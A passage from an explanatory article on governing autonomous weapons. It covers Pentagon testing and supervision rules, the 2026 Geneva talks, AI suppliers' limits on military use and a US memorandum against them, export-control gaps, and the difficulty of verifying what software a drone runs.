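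Ten projects can't represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but few people are available to help them. The office that teaches the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled three of the posts by February, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Arms Control Association reports that the administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. The directive relies on that office to set testing standards, so a cut of this size could weaken the testing rules even if their text stays the same.

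Congress may write some safeguards into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way for people to intervene or stop them, and record how they select targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses, which would help researchers estimate how often these weapons go wrong. The draft would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

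A strict reading of the supervision requirement would rule out a munition like the Harpy, which nobody can correct once it is out of contact. The committee probably did not intend this, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft binds the Pentagon only if Congress enacts it, and the final wording could be weaker.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines these weapons and sets out what limits should apply to them. The Hindustan Times reported in October that the text was still unpublished.

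A five-day review conference followed in November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Yeni Safak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

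Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but governments will start work without knowing whether they are writing a treaty or a set of recommendations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It points to a UN committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Supporters also argue that waiting is dangerous because armies are already using such weapons.

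A ban on targeting people would be fairly easy to interpret. A radar-hunting drone would comply, although it could still kill the radar's crew. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a threshold, because every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree.

In earlier rounds of the talks, American diplomats argued that the law of war already covers these weapons and that greater precision could spare civilians. Russia has also maintained that existing law is enough. In a June memorandum, the current US administration also accused rivals of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A government that believes this will expect to be the only one obeying a treaty.

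Existing law does little to prevent a long failure, because it restricts what a commander may attack but not how long a faulty weapon can keep attacking. The concern that countries would cheat on a new treaty is harder to dismiss. Supporters could reply that a treaty would still restrain its members and put pressure on other countries, but Russia, which has apparently already tested autonomous drones on a Ukrainian city, might not respond to that pressure.

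### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also refuse some military uses of their AI. When the Pentagon pressed AI laboratories in 2026 to allow all lawful uses of their models, Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that a human should make the final decision to use force. The company was already supplying AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

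The June memorandum makes refusals like this riskier for a company. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

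The government has a good argument against letting suppliers hold an off switch. A company that held one could turn off a ship's missile defences in the middle of a battle, and so could a hacker who broke into the company. But the supplier may be the first to discover a fault that every copy of its model shares. It could not withdraw the model by itself, so it would have to warn the military and wait. The memorandum does not specifically require suppliers to report such faults quickly.

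Refusals have a limited effect, because the Pentagon can turn to another company and a small drone doesn't need an advanced language model. Nvidia says it designed the modules found in the Russian drones for civilian robotics and doesn't sell them in Russia, but they are available from resellers.

Export controls leave the same gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, is strictest about anything that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Neither covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

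### Checking what a drone runs

A treaty might allow last-mile autonomy but forbid drones that choose their own targets. Outsiders would struggle to enforce it, because the two kinds of drone can look identical and even the wreckage may not show which kind it came from. The drone computers in Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, but an army that wanted to hide a forbidden mode could encrypt its drones cheaply.

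Inspecting drones before a war would not help for long, since their owner could load different software the next day.

A treaty that capped ammunition or endurance would be easier to verify than one that defined permitted software, since an inspector can weigh a warhead, count missile racks or measure a fuel tank. But it would do little about small drones that each carry a single warhead, because their danger comes mostly from their numbers.

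Records like those the Senate draft would require could help a government show that a strike was an accident. If a drone stored how it had chosen its target, the government could share that record with the country that was hit. That country would need some way to verify the record, and a government that had attacked on purpose could claim that its record was destroyed with the drone.
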